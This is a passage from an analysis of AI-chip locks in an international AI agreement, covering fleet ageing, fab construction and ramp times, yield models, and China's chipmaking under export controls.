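### Why ageing does not weaken the lock until supply stops

A lock keeps its hold after the original chips retire if the state replaces them with new locked ones. Suppose a state has 600 locked chips that each last six years. Every year 100 of them retire and the state buys 100 new locked chips. After ten years none of the original chips are left, but the state still has 600 locked chips with an average age of three years, and it would lose as much by leaving as it would have at the start. If the state had stopped buying chips when the agreement started, the lock would have lost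 its hold after six years.

Ageing reduces the penalty only after supply has stopped. Of the chips left idle if the state leaves, 500 would otherwise still be in service after one year, 300 after three years and none after six.

Renewal protects the lock only if the replacement chips are locked too. If the state began a gradual exit by replacing each retiring chip with an unlocked one of its own, half of the same fleet would be unlocked after three years.

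Growth makes the penalty last longer because it keeps the fleet young. With 50 per cent annual growth and six-year lives, 61 per cent of the chips are at most two years old, compared with 33 per cent in a fleet that isn't growing. Their average age is 1.9 years instead of three, so the average chip has about four years of service left when the state leaves. Three years after supply stops, 77 per cent of the chips would still be in service, compared with half in a fleet that wasn't growing.

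A steady rate of loss avoids the sudden cut-off of a fixed service life. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, combines breakdowns and obsolescence in a single rate. Let λ be the rate of permanent failure and ω the rate at which the best new hardware improves. Compared with the frontier, the output of a group of chips bought together then falls to this share after *t* years:

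e^(−λ*t*) · e^(−ω*t*) = e^(−(λ + ω)*t*)

The two rates simply add up to the depreciation rate δ. Summing the output over *T* years gives

service lost = (1 − e^(−(λ + ω)*T*)) / (λ + ω)

The loss is measured in years of the fleet's full output on the day of exit. If 1 per cent of chips fail each year and obsolescence does not matter, a state that loses its fleet for six years loses 5.8 years of output. If new chips also improve as fast as 16-bit arithmetic speed has, ω is 0.48 and the loss falls to 1.9 years of output.

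Turyshev derived the formula to plan how often an orbital data centre should replace its computing hardware, and suggests every three to five years. Electricity is scarce in orbit, so ω in the formula stands for improvement in performance per watt. A state with plenty of spare power would have less reason to value that improvement.

### Lost chips and lost purchases

A state that leaves the agreement could lose the use of the chips it already owns and the chance to buy more. Only the first loss requires a lock, because if the remaining members control the suppliers, they can refuse to sell even to a state whose existing chips all run freely. The loss of existing chips is greatest on the day the state leaves and then shrinks, while the loss from missed purchases starts at zero and grows.

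Suppose a state leaves the agreement with 1 million H100-equivalents, all under lock, and 1 per cent of them would have failed each year. If it had stayed, it would have replaced the failed chips and either kept its fleet the same size or expanded it by 50 per cent a year.

| Years after exit | Idle chips that would still work | Missed purchases, no growth | Missed purchases, 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
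| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 510,000 |
| 2 | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,270,000 |
| 3 | 970,000 | 30,000 | 2,405,000 |
| 5 | 951,000 | 49,000 | 6,643,000 |

At 50 per cent growth, the loss from missed purchases overtakes the loss from idle chips after about 20 months, and after five years the idle chips account for only an eighth of the total. At 150 per cent growth, it does so after nine months. When growth is fast, a lock therefore matters mainly because it makes the loss immediate, whereas an embargo alone would take many months to do comparable damage. If the agreement has stopped growth, idle chips still account for about 95 per cent of the loss after five years, so the lock matters much more.

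China's experience under export controls gives some idea of what restricting chip purchases does without a lock. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its figures, so China's total cannot have fallen in this data, and its share fell because others were buying faster.

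The 5 per cent figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented capacity and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Rented capacity should be counted with lost purchases, because the host countries could cut off access without a lock.

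Growth elsewhere also reduces the relative value of the chips a state holds on the day it exits. Suppose a departing state had as much computing power as a rival that stayed in the agreement, and managed to get all its locked chips running again. If the rival's computing power grew by 50 per cent a year, the state would have 44 per cent of its rival's capacity after two years and 13 per cent after five, even if none of its chips failed. At 150 per cent growth, it would have 16 per cent after two years and 1 per cent after five. Breaking the locks would therefore do little to keep such a state competitive for long.

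These comparisons may understate how quickly a fleet that stopped growing would fall behind. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and acknowledges that actual performance can differ. In the year when capacity by this measure grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If both rates continued, after two years the fleet would have 15 per cent of its rival's arithmetic capacity but only 5 per cent of its rival's capacity to run agents.

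*GATE* assumes that hardware progress improves only newly bought chips, while software progress makes every chip more useful, including old ones. It cites studies in which the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Locked chips would also have become more useful if they had kept running, so the work the state forgoes could grow even as some of its idle chips fail.

A calculation that includes both losses must count hardware progress only once. In H100-equivalents, an old chip keeps its full value until it fails, and the gains from newer chips appear under missed purchases, so applying the obsolescence rate ω to the idle chips as well would count that progress twice. The combined rate is more suitable when the calculation leaves out missed purchases and the state cares only about how its old chips compare with the frontier.

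The replacement time covers only the chips the state already owned. In the 50 per cent case, the state's home-made chips would reach 951,000 H100-equivalents after five years, enough to replace the locked ones. If the state had stayed in the agreement, it would have had about 7.6 million H100-equivalents by then.

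## How long it takes to build a fab and bring it to full output

A state that has lost its locked chips can make replacements only once it has a fab that produces accelerators. If it can buy any tools it wants and has already mastered the manufacturing process, it needs about two to three years to reach first production and another one or two to reach full output. If it also has to develop the process, it needs roughly five to seven years. A state cut off from foreign tools would take longer, so these times are close to a minimum.

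### From an empty site to full output

Suitable sites for fabs are hard to find. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a fab needs water, electricity, skilled workers, transport links, a large plot with little seismic activity, and room nearby for suppliers. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Vibration disrupts the machines, so the site should be well away from motorways and railways.

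Design and permits come next, but they need not delay the work for long. The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that permits add only a few months, because fab construction is highly modular and builders can start on some parts while waiting for approval of others.

Builders then put up the shell, fit out the cleanroom and connect the utilities. A large fab typically takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 5,600 miles of cable, according to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the engineering company Exyte, reported in Semiconductor Digest. Finishing in 20 months would require an average of 7,500 to 10,000 workers, each working 200 hours a month.

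A fab of this size holds about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gases, water and other supplies. An EUV lithography machine arrives in 40 freight containers, carried by 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Installing the first group of machines and getting them to work together takes months, according to Tom's Hardware. The fab can then start making chips in small volumes.

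Before it sells anything, the fab has to qualify its process by showing that the whole line reliably produces working chips. Engineers send trial wafers through every step, and an advanced chip now takes more than 1,000 steps to make, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. Customers also have to test their own designs on the new line. Qualifying the line and raising its output can take up to a year after the tools are installed, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025), and the most advanced chips may need longer.

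The last stage is the ramp, in which output and yield rise to their planned levels. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, a total of three to five years for the world's most experienced maker of advanced chips.

### What the averages measure

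VerWey's study is the broadest source on construction times. It covers 635 fabs on new sites that started construction in 1990 or later and were producing by the end of 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or just under two years, to go from the start of construction to production. The averages differ by region:

| Region | Average days | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
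| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

Fab construction has slowed in the United States and sped up in China, the two countries most likely to lead an AI agreement. The average American construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 14 fabs in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642. China was also the fastest builder of very large fabs, with capacity for at least 100,000 wafers a month, at 655 days. However, foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of China's advanced fabs, so the Chinese figures are better evidence of how fast China can build fabs than of how fast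 Chinese firms can master advanced production.

The gap between countries looks wider in Exyte's figures. Blaschitz said a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months to build (19 in another account of his remarks), compared with 38 months for a fab in the United States and 34 in Europe. The American figure runs from permits and design to the point where wafer production can begin, while VerWey counts from the start of construction. VerWey's American average for the 2010s is about 30 months, so the two figures agree if permits and design take about eight months.

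The Taiwanese figure is for a single fab. Both accounts describe it as the time taken to build, so it may exclude permits and design, in which case part of the twofold difference comes from measuring different things. VerWey measures from the same starting point in every country, and by his figures American fabs took 43 per cent longer than Taiwanese ones in the 2010s. McKinsey's more recent estimates, which also exclude permits and design, are 12 to 16 months in China and Taiwan and 24 months in the United States and Europe.

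All of these figures stop at or near first production, when output may be very low. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, for example, counts a fab as in production from its first trial run of wafers. LaPedus's *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?* quotes an analyst at the industry association SEMI who puts the time from the start of construction to volume production at 18 months to two years, less than TSMC's own estimate.

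VerWey's average is also a little optimistic as a forecast. The sample excludes projects that stalled or were still unfinished at the end of 2020, so it misses the longest delays. It also spans three decades and all kinds of chips, and includes many fabs much simpler than one for accelerators. But it leaves out extensions to existing fabs, which leading firms often use to add capacity. A state that already has a suitable site with power, water and trained staff could build an extension faster than the average suggests.

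### Recent projects, planned and actual

Five recent fabs show how far schedules can slip even when the builder has access to every tool it needs.

| Fab | Original target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Volume production due in second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | End of 2024 | In volume production since end of 2024 |
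| Samsung Taylor, first fab | Second half of 2024 | Due to start by end of 2026 |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | Due to start in 2030 or 2031 |

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began building in 2021. It planned to have the first fab in full production in 2024, but it could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment and had safety and management problems on the site. Fortune (2024) reported that the company then moved the target to 2025. TSMC announced that high-volume production started in the fourth quarter of 2024, more than four years after the decision to build. The fab now makes over 100 million chips a year for Apple alone, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

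A finished building is a poor guide to when a fab will produce chips, as TSMC's second Arizona fab shows. TSMC first aimed to start production there in 2026, and then in 2027 or 2028. A federal funding summary from late 2024, published by NIST, gave 2028. Focus Taiwan reported that in January 2026 TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because customers wanted the chips sooner. The structure was complete in 2025, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected equipment to start moving in only in the last quarter of 2026. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, volume production will follow roughly nine to fourteen months later. Construction of the third fab began in April 2025 and its tools are due in September 2027, so the building stage alone should take 29 months.

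TSMC announced its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in November 2021, started building it in April 2022 and reached volume production on schedule at the end of 2024, 32 months after construction began. But the fab makes image sensors and other specialised chips that are much easier to produce than accelerators. TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips at a second Kumamoto fab, with volume production in 2028.

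Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is about two years late. When the company announced the fab in November 2021, it expected to have it running in the second half of 2024. Reports on its progress conflict. Farooqui's *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (2026) described production as having started by September. But Wang's *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (2026) reported in November that trial runs might begin in the second half of December, so any earlier production was probably on a very small scale. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* gave early 2027 as the date for full-scale production.

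Intel's fab in New Albany, Ohio, has the longest delay. Intel meant to deliver chips from it in 2025, but now plans to finish building it in 2030 and start operating it in 2030 or 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*. Much of the delay was a business decision. *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reported in August that Intel adjusts the timetable to customer demand. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel also cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran short of capacity. A government that urgently needed accelerators would not wait for customers, so Ohio is a poor guide to how long construction has to take.

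At the fast end, TSMC plans another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, where it already makes such chips. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October 2026 that production was due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. That schedule is in line with Exyte's and McKinsey's figures for Taiwan, and is a realistic best case for a builder with its own process, a home site, experienced contractors and good relationships with all its suppliers.

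### Why large chips need a very clean process

A new fab's early wafers contain many dies that don't work. A die is the piece of silicon that carries one processor, or part of one, and a fab prints dozens or hundreds of them on each wafer. A speck of dust or a slightly misaligned pattern can ruin a die. The simplest textbook model assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer and that one is enough to kill a die:

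yield = e^(−*A* · *D*)

Here *A* is the area of the die in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Because the area is in the exponent, defects ruin a much larger share of large dies than of small ones. The main die of an H100 covers about 8 square centimetres, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 60 of them. A phone processor covers roughly 1 square centimetre.

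| Defects per square cm | Yield of a 1 sq cm die | Yield of an 8 sq cm die | Good large dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 27 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 40 |

A fab with 0.5 defects per square centimetre could therefore sell phone chips while producing hardly any large accelerators. Real yields are better than the formula implies, because designers add spare parts to their chips. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main processing blocks switched on, so a chip with a defective block can still be sold. But large chips still have lower yields than small ones, so a new fab that is making phone chips may not be able to make accelerators in quantity.

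Engineers raise yield by finding out why dies fail. They inspect wafers between steps, test the finished dies, trace faults to a particular machine or recipe, change it and try again. A wafer usually spends around three months in a leading-edge fab, so engineers can wait a long time for the final test of a change made early in the process. Inspections between steps give them partial results sooner. Each step also has to be almost perfect. If each of 1,000 steps independently ruined 0.1 per cent of dies, only 37 per cent would survive them all. If each step ruined 0.01 per cent, 90 per cent would survive.

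Rare faults show up only when a fab processes many wafers, so part of the learning has to happen while the fab is increasing output. TSMC's newest process, N2, entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 with what the company called good yield. Two quarters later, it brought in only 3 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30 per cent for the previous generation, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

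### Copying a process or developing one

TSMC's first Arizona fab avoided most of this learning because it uses N4, a process TSMC already ran in Taiwan. The company could bring over working recipes and knew what good results looked like. Fortune reported in October 2024, before high-volume production began, that early yields in Arizona were higher than in Taiwan, and TSMC later described them as comparable. The staffing problems had delayed the fab but did not leave it with poor yields.

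TSMC is more cautious with a new process. It reserves land in Taiwan for its newest generation because its research teams have to work closely with the first production lines. On the July 2026 call, Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, the successor to N2, build the capacity and ramp up production. By then, TSMC was getting a yield of close to 90 per cent on an A14 memory test chip, but it planned only limited early output (risk production) in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

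Wei has a commercial interest in making his business sound difficult. He told investors there were "no shortcuts" when they asked about rivals and about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a new chip venture. Five to seven years is also the time needed to make chips more advanced than any made before. A state trying to match an older chip such as the H100 would know that it can be made and could hire engineers who have worked on similar chips, so it might need less time than TSMC needs for A14.

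But a newcomer lacks many things that TSMC has, including staff who have brought several earlier generations of chips to full output and records of what went wrong each time. Samsung has decades of experience, but Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that its success in Texas still depends on reaching competitive yields and stable output there. A state with a modest chip industry would probably learn more slowly than Samsung, even with the same machines.

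Chip designers also have to adapt to the process. Wei said that a customer choosing a new manufacturer must study its technology, make test chips and prepare for production, which takes about five years, including building and ramping up the capacity. A government could save some of that time by having its designers and fab work together from the start, but it could not expect a foreign accelerator's design to work unchanged on its own process.

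### What money and urgency can speed up

Construction is the easiest stage to speed up. TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025), citing reports of a talk by Blaschitz, attributes slow building in the United States and Europe to lengthy permitting and the lack of round-the-clock work. A government in an emergency could waive the permits and pay for night shifts. It could also afford to overspend on the building, which accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a total cost of more than $20 billion. Experience would be harder to obtain. Blaschitz says Taiwanese contractors can work from drawings with half the usual detail because they build fabs all the time.

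If an American emergency programme matched Taiwan's average building speed in the 2010s, it would save about nine months of construction and perhaps several more on permits. China already builds nearly as fast as Taiwan, so it would gain less from such measures.

A state that already has advanced fabs could skip the building stage. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips because this adds capacity sooner than new fabs would. A government could likewise order a fab to make accelerators instead of phone processors, if its process was good enough for large dies.

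Money can partly make up for poor yield as well. A commercial fab with a 10 per cent yield would lose a lot of money, but a government might accept the loss. Designers could also split each large processor into several smaller dies. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a wafer yields about one good 8-square-centimetre die. If the same wafer held about 240 dies of 2 square centimetres instead, about 88 would work, enough for 22 four-die processors. This would require more complicated packaging and slow the links within each processor. Low yield would still use up time on scarce machines, so a state with few tools would benefit most from improving it.

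Tool deliveries are harder to speed up. Even in a free market, the makers of the most complex machines have limited capacity. An analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. A government could outbid other buyers for machines already in production, but it would have to wait for any that required new capacity at ASML or its suppliers.

The current shortage of AI chips gives a good indication of how much money can speed up new fabs. TSMC cannot meet demand, so it has a strong reason to expand quickly, and it plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It has moved its second Arizona fab forward by perhaps a year, from 2028 to the second half of 2027. Wei still expected supply to remain very tight in 2027. A wartime government might build somewhat faster, but it would still have to install the tools in order, wait for wafers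 to pass through the line and correct faults as they appeared.

### From wafers to accelerators

Chipmakers usually give a fab's capacity in wafers a month. To convert this into accelerators, one needs to know how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of them work and how many go into each accelerator:

accelerators a year = 12 × wafers a month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

A fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 large dies on each and a yield of 50 per cent, would make 7.2 million dies a year, of which 3.6 million would work. Nvidia's B200 joins two large dies in one package, so a similar design would give 1.8 million accelerators a year. If each die performed as well as an H100, the fab would add 3.6 million H100-equivalents a year. Dies with a fifth of that performance would add 720,000.

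A fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month is fairly small. McKinsey's standard example of a fab processes 400,000 a year, or about 33,000 a month. If a fab of that size made large dies at a 50 per cent yield, it could supply 6 million two-die accelerators a year. A single fab could therefore replace a large fleet if it reached full output on a good process.

During the ramp, output is much lower because the fab processes fewer wafers and a smaller share of its dies work. If the smaller fab averages 5,000 wafers a month in its first year, with a 20 per cent yield, it produces 720,000 good dies. That is enough for 360,000 accelerators, a fifth of its eventual annual output. If it averages 8,000 wafers a month and a 40 per cent yield in the second year, it makes about 1.15 million accelerators. The two-year total would be about 1.5 million, less than the fab would make in ten and a half months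 at full output.

Published capacity figures can mislead. The OECD defines capacity as the largest number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of yield or die size. It also converts wafer counts to the older 200-millimetre size. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a fab listed at 22,500 wafers a month in OECD units processes only 10,000 of the wafers in this example. Multiplying 22,500 by 60 dies per wafer would overestimate output by 125 per cent.

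Good dies also need packaging and memory before they become accelerators. The B200 has eight stacks of HBM, so making 1.8 million similar accelerators a year would require 14.4 million stacks, which come from a different kind of factory. If 10 per cent of the packages failed in assembly, output would fall to 1.62 million, and each failure would waste two good dies and possibly their memory. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. TSMC began early work on its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, more than a year after its first fab there reached volume production.

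## Making AI chips without foreign tools and the evidence from China

A state that withdrew from an AI agreement would probably lose access to chipmaking tools as well as chips, because many of the same countries supply both. It would then need longer to build a fab than normal construction times suggest. China is the only large case for judging how much longer. The United States restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and to rented computing power in November 2026. Four years after the first controls, Chinese firms make hundreds of thousands of AI chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest of these firms, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that more than two-fifths of Huawei's output will depend on foreign memory.

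### Lithography

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. How fine the pattern can be depends on the wavelength of the light, λ, and on the numerical aperture, *NA*, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather:

smallest half-pitch = *k* · λ / *NA*

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and *k* is a factor that engineers cannot reduce below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with a numerical aperture of 1.35, which limits the half-pitch to about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with a numerical aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

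ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses DUV machines instead and gets finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, for example printing every second line first and then the ones in between. It had made some 7-nanometre-class chips this way before the October 2022 controls.

With this technique, called multipatterning, a fab that exposes a layer four times instead of once needs four times as many machines to process that layer at the same rate. Each exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure ruins 1 per cent of the dies. With one exposure per layer, 82 per cent of the dies survive, but with four per layer only 45 per cent do.

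SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser. It thinks SMIC will be unable to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, and that TSMC's processes will stay about twice as dense throughout.

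China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), the builders were former ASML engineers who worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* adds that they finished it in early 2025 and the government wants working chips from it by 2028.

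The 2028 target implies that the prototype was not yet making advanced chips, although some coverage said it already could. No public report of a working chip had appeared by early December 2026. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China can go faster because it is copying a design that works and has hired people who know it. Still, a fab needs machines that run reliably around the clock, and Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have them until after 2030.

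### Other tools and spare parts

A fab also needs machines to deposit, etch, polish and inspect each layer. The main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China imported most of its advanced tools before the controls and still depends on foreign equipment, much of which it can buy legally.

The controls have gaps because they differ between countries and types of machine. Epoch AI reviewed the tools needed to stack chips and found that a Chinese firm cannot freely buy Lam's machines for etching the vertical channels that carry signals between layers, but can buy Tokyo Electron's. The controls cover the machines that fill those channels with metal, but not those that cut, align, bond or inspect the chips. A state that left an agreement might not find such gaps if all the supplier countries were members and applied the same rules.

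Chinese toolmakers are replacing some imports. Naura unveiled a machine for bonding chips in March 2026, and Hwatsing has become the leading domestic maker of polishing machines. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reported a forecast that China will be 66 per cent self-sufficient in advanced-node chips by 2035. Even if that is right, China would still get about a third of these chips from abroad 13 years after the first controls.

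Losing spare parts and servicing would affect a fab sooner than losing access to new machines, because it would reduce existing output rather than only prevent expansion. A production line runs only as fast as its slowest step. If a shortage of parts idled three of a fab's ten critical lithography machines, output would drop by up to 30 per cent even if every other machine worked. China's experience is weak evidence of how serious this would be, because its fabs have never faced a complete cut-off. The EUV team, for example, found ASML parts on the second-hand market.

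### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on China's output of AI chips. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Manufacturers make HBM by thinning memory dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacking them and connecting them with vertical channels, which requires difficult packaging as well as chipmaking.

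China made almost no HBM when the United States restricted sales in December 2024, but its firms had time to stockpile it. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It expects this stock to run out in 2026, after which China will have to rely on smuggling and its own factories.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimates how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM:

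| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM each month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

These wafers become finished AI chips about five months later, and Huawei has to share them with other Chinese designers. Chinese HBM is also two generations behind the best. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

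Growth could be much faster after that. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's HBM capacity rises 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Capacity would have to roughly double every year. Even then, Huawei's 2030 output would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Huawei can partly avoid the shortage by using slower memory. Its Ascend 950PR probably uses memory related to the kind found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The chip reads data at half the speed of its predecessor, the 910C. That matters less when a model is processing a user's prompt than when it is writing the answer, because processing the prompt takes more arithmetic for each byte read. A state that had lost its accelerators could also use slower memory to run some AI services before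 it learned to make HBM.

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### Advanced packaging

Advanced packaging places processor dies and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC leads in this too, but China is stronger in packaging than in lithography or memory. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder.

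China can still buy most of the tools. Besi, a Dutch company that makes hybrid-bonding machines, got about 27 per cent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

Huawei is counting on packaging to make up for SMIC's older process. It plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950 of 2026. The new process adds only 20 per cent to density, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come mainly from larger dies and more dies in each package. Nvidia is using the same methods, and TSMC plans to make its largest packages about 2.5 times as large over the same two years.

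Huawei wants to stack processor dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans the first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

Stacking is much easier with small dies. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. If each stack needs two good dies and nobody tests them first, about half the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the large ones. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of the extra loss from joining good dies to bad ones, but most of the large dies would still be defective. Heat is another obstacle to stacking AI chips, which give off hundreds of watts, compared with about ten for a phone chip.

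### What China makes now

SMIC does not publish capacity or yield figures for its 7-nanometre-class processes, but the phone-chip example allows a rough estimate of yield. A yield of 70 per cent on a 137-square-millimetre die implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield.

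A wafer holds about 140 of the smaller dies. If 35 per cent of them work, each wafer provides enough for about 25 Ascend 950s, which have two dies each. Huawei's expected output of 1.07 million of these chips in 2026 would then take about 3,500 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses, or about a tenth of the capacity of McKinsey's standard fab. If the true yield were half as high, Huawei would need about 7,000 wafers a month.

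On these assumptions, Huawei would run out of HBM before it ran out of wafers. But SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve Huawei's competitors. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that the lack of wafers is a more immediate problem for China's AI chip industry than chip design.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The table shows where the chips' memory comes from. It divides the total in H100-equivalents between the models using the 950's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about half that of an H100.

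| Ascend chips made in 2026 | Units | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR with slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 910C with stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Without foreign memory, output in 2026 would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and only 120,000 of those would have HBM. China may also be less independent than the 910C suggests, because a teardown found that TSMC made the chip's processor dies. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, in breach of US controls.

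A US Commerce Department official said that Huawei could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while other estimates were close to a million, according to the Washington Examiner. Some of the difference may come from whether an estimate includes chips with foreign-made dies. Huawei's 2025 output would equal about 630,000 H100s if all 800,000 chips were 910Cs, but the true figure was lower because some were weaker 910Bs.

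Other Chinese firms add a little to these totals. If Huawei makes about 80 per cent of the AI computing power produced in China, as Epoch AI assumes, the country will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Feith's *AI and the American Dream* cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which puts Huawei's 2026 production at only 1 to 2 per cent of US production.

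All these figures are based on peak speeds, which are probably harder to reach in practice on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. However, Huawei does better when chips are compared by how fast they can read memory. Its expected output in 2028 using only Chinese HBM is then 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent.

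### A large share of a small market

Chinese chips now dominate their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports figures from TrendForce:

| Share of China's AI server market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips designed by Chinese internet companies | 20% | 23% |
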